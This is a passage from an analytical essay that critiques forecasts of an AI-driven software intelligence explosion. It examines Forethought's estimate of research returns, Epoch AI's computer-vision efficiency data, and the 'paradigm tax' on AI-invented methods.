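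They also affect whether the model predicts an acceleration at all, which it does only if r is above 1. Forethought starts its estimate of r from Epoch AI's data on computer vision and, after several adjustments, arrives at 3. It then multiplies by 9/16, because efficiency in Epoch AI's data doubled every 9 months, whereas Hernandez and Brown, who held the performance level fixed, found a doubling time of 16 months. The result is 1.7, which an allowance for progress before 2030 reduces to the final median of 1.2. Without the 9/16, the same allowance would give 2.1, much further above 1.

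The forecast about AI research therefore starts from image recognition. An earlier forecasting tool, Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, made the adjustment between domains explicit. It started from the rate of progress in computer vision, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, and applied a "domain transfer multiplier" that the user has to choose, because progress towards AI that could transform the economy might be faster or slower than progress in vision.

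### A ceiling for AI research alone

Forecasters have a good reply to much of this. They are asking what happens when AI automates AI research, so they need the ceiling only for that distribution of tasks, and they can legitimately count the gain from leaving out poetry. The estimate of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude then applies only to AI research, not to medicine or plumbing.

Forethought's 2026 essay extends its argument from AI research to other jobs by claiming that learning algorithms transfer between fields much better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess is no use at Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm learned both games. The transformer began with text and now also handles images, sound and the control of robots. The author suggests that AI companies could develop a sample-efficient learner on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones, and repeat until it transfers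 well. He asks how efficient the result would be on the distribution of real-world tasks, so he too treats efficiency as relative to the tasks. His examples are good evidence that one algorithm can work in many fields, but they don't show how close it comes to the best possible learner in any of them.

The reply also assumes that AI research will remain the same kind of work while AI transforms it. The essay gives a reason to doubt this. AI will first match human researchers with the help of an enormous amount of human writing and code about today's methods. No such material will exist for the new methods it invents, so an AI that needs far more examples than a person does may fall behind people again on those methods. The essay calls this the "paradigm tax". The AI's learning algorithm doesn't change, but its discoveries change the mix of tasks, and so the average number of examples it needs.

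The author expects AI companies to deal with this tax by generating practice material and improving their learning methods. He thinks the delay would be about the same for each new paradigm, so each step could still be faster than the last, and he would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. This depends on the delay staying the same size. It would grow, and could cancel the acceleration, if each new paradigm had less in common with everything before it, and it would shrink if the new methods were simpler than the old ones. There is no evidence yet either way, because no AI has yet brought about a change of paradigm itself.

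Forecasters could define the work by its purpose, for example as whatever raises an AI's capability most for a given amount of computation. That definition would still apply if methods changed, but the tasks it covers would depend on what the AI had already discovered. Two companies that started with the same software and pursued different ideas could therefore end up with different ceilings on software improvement.
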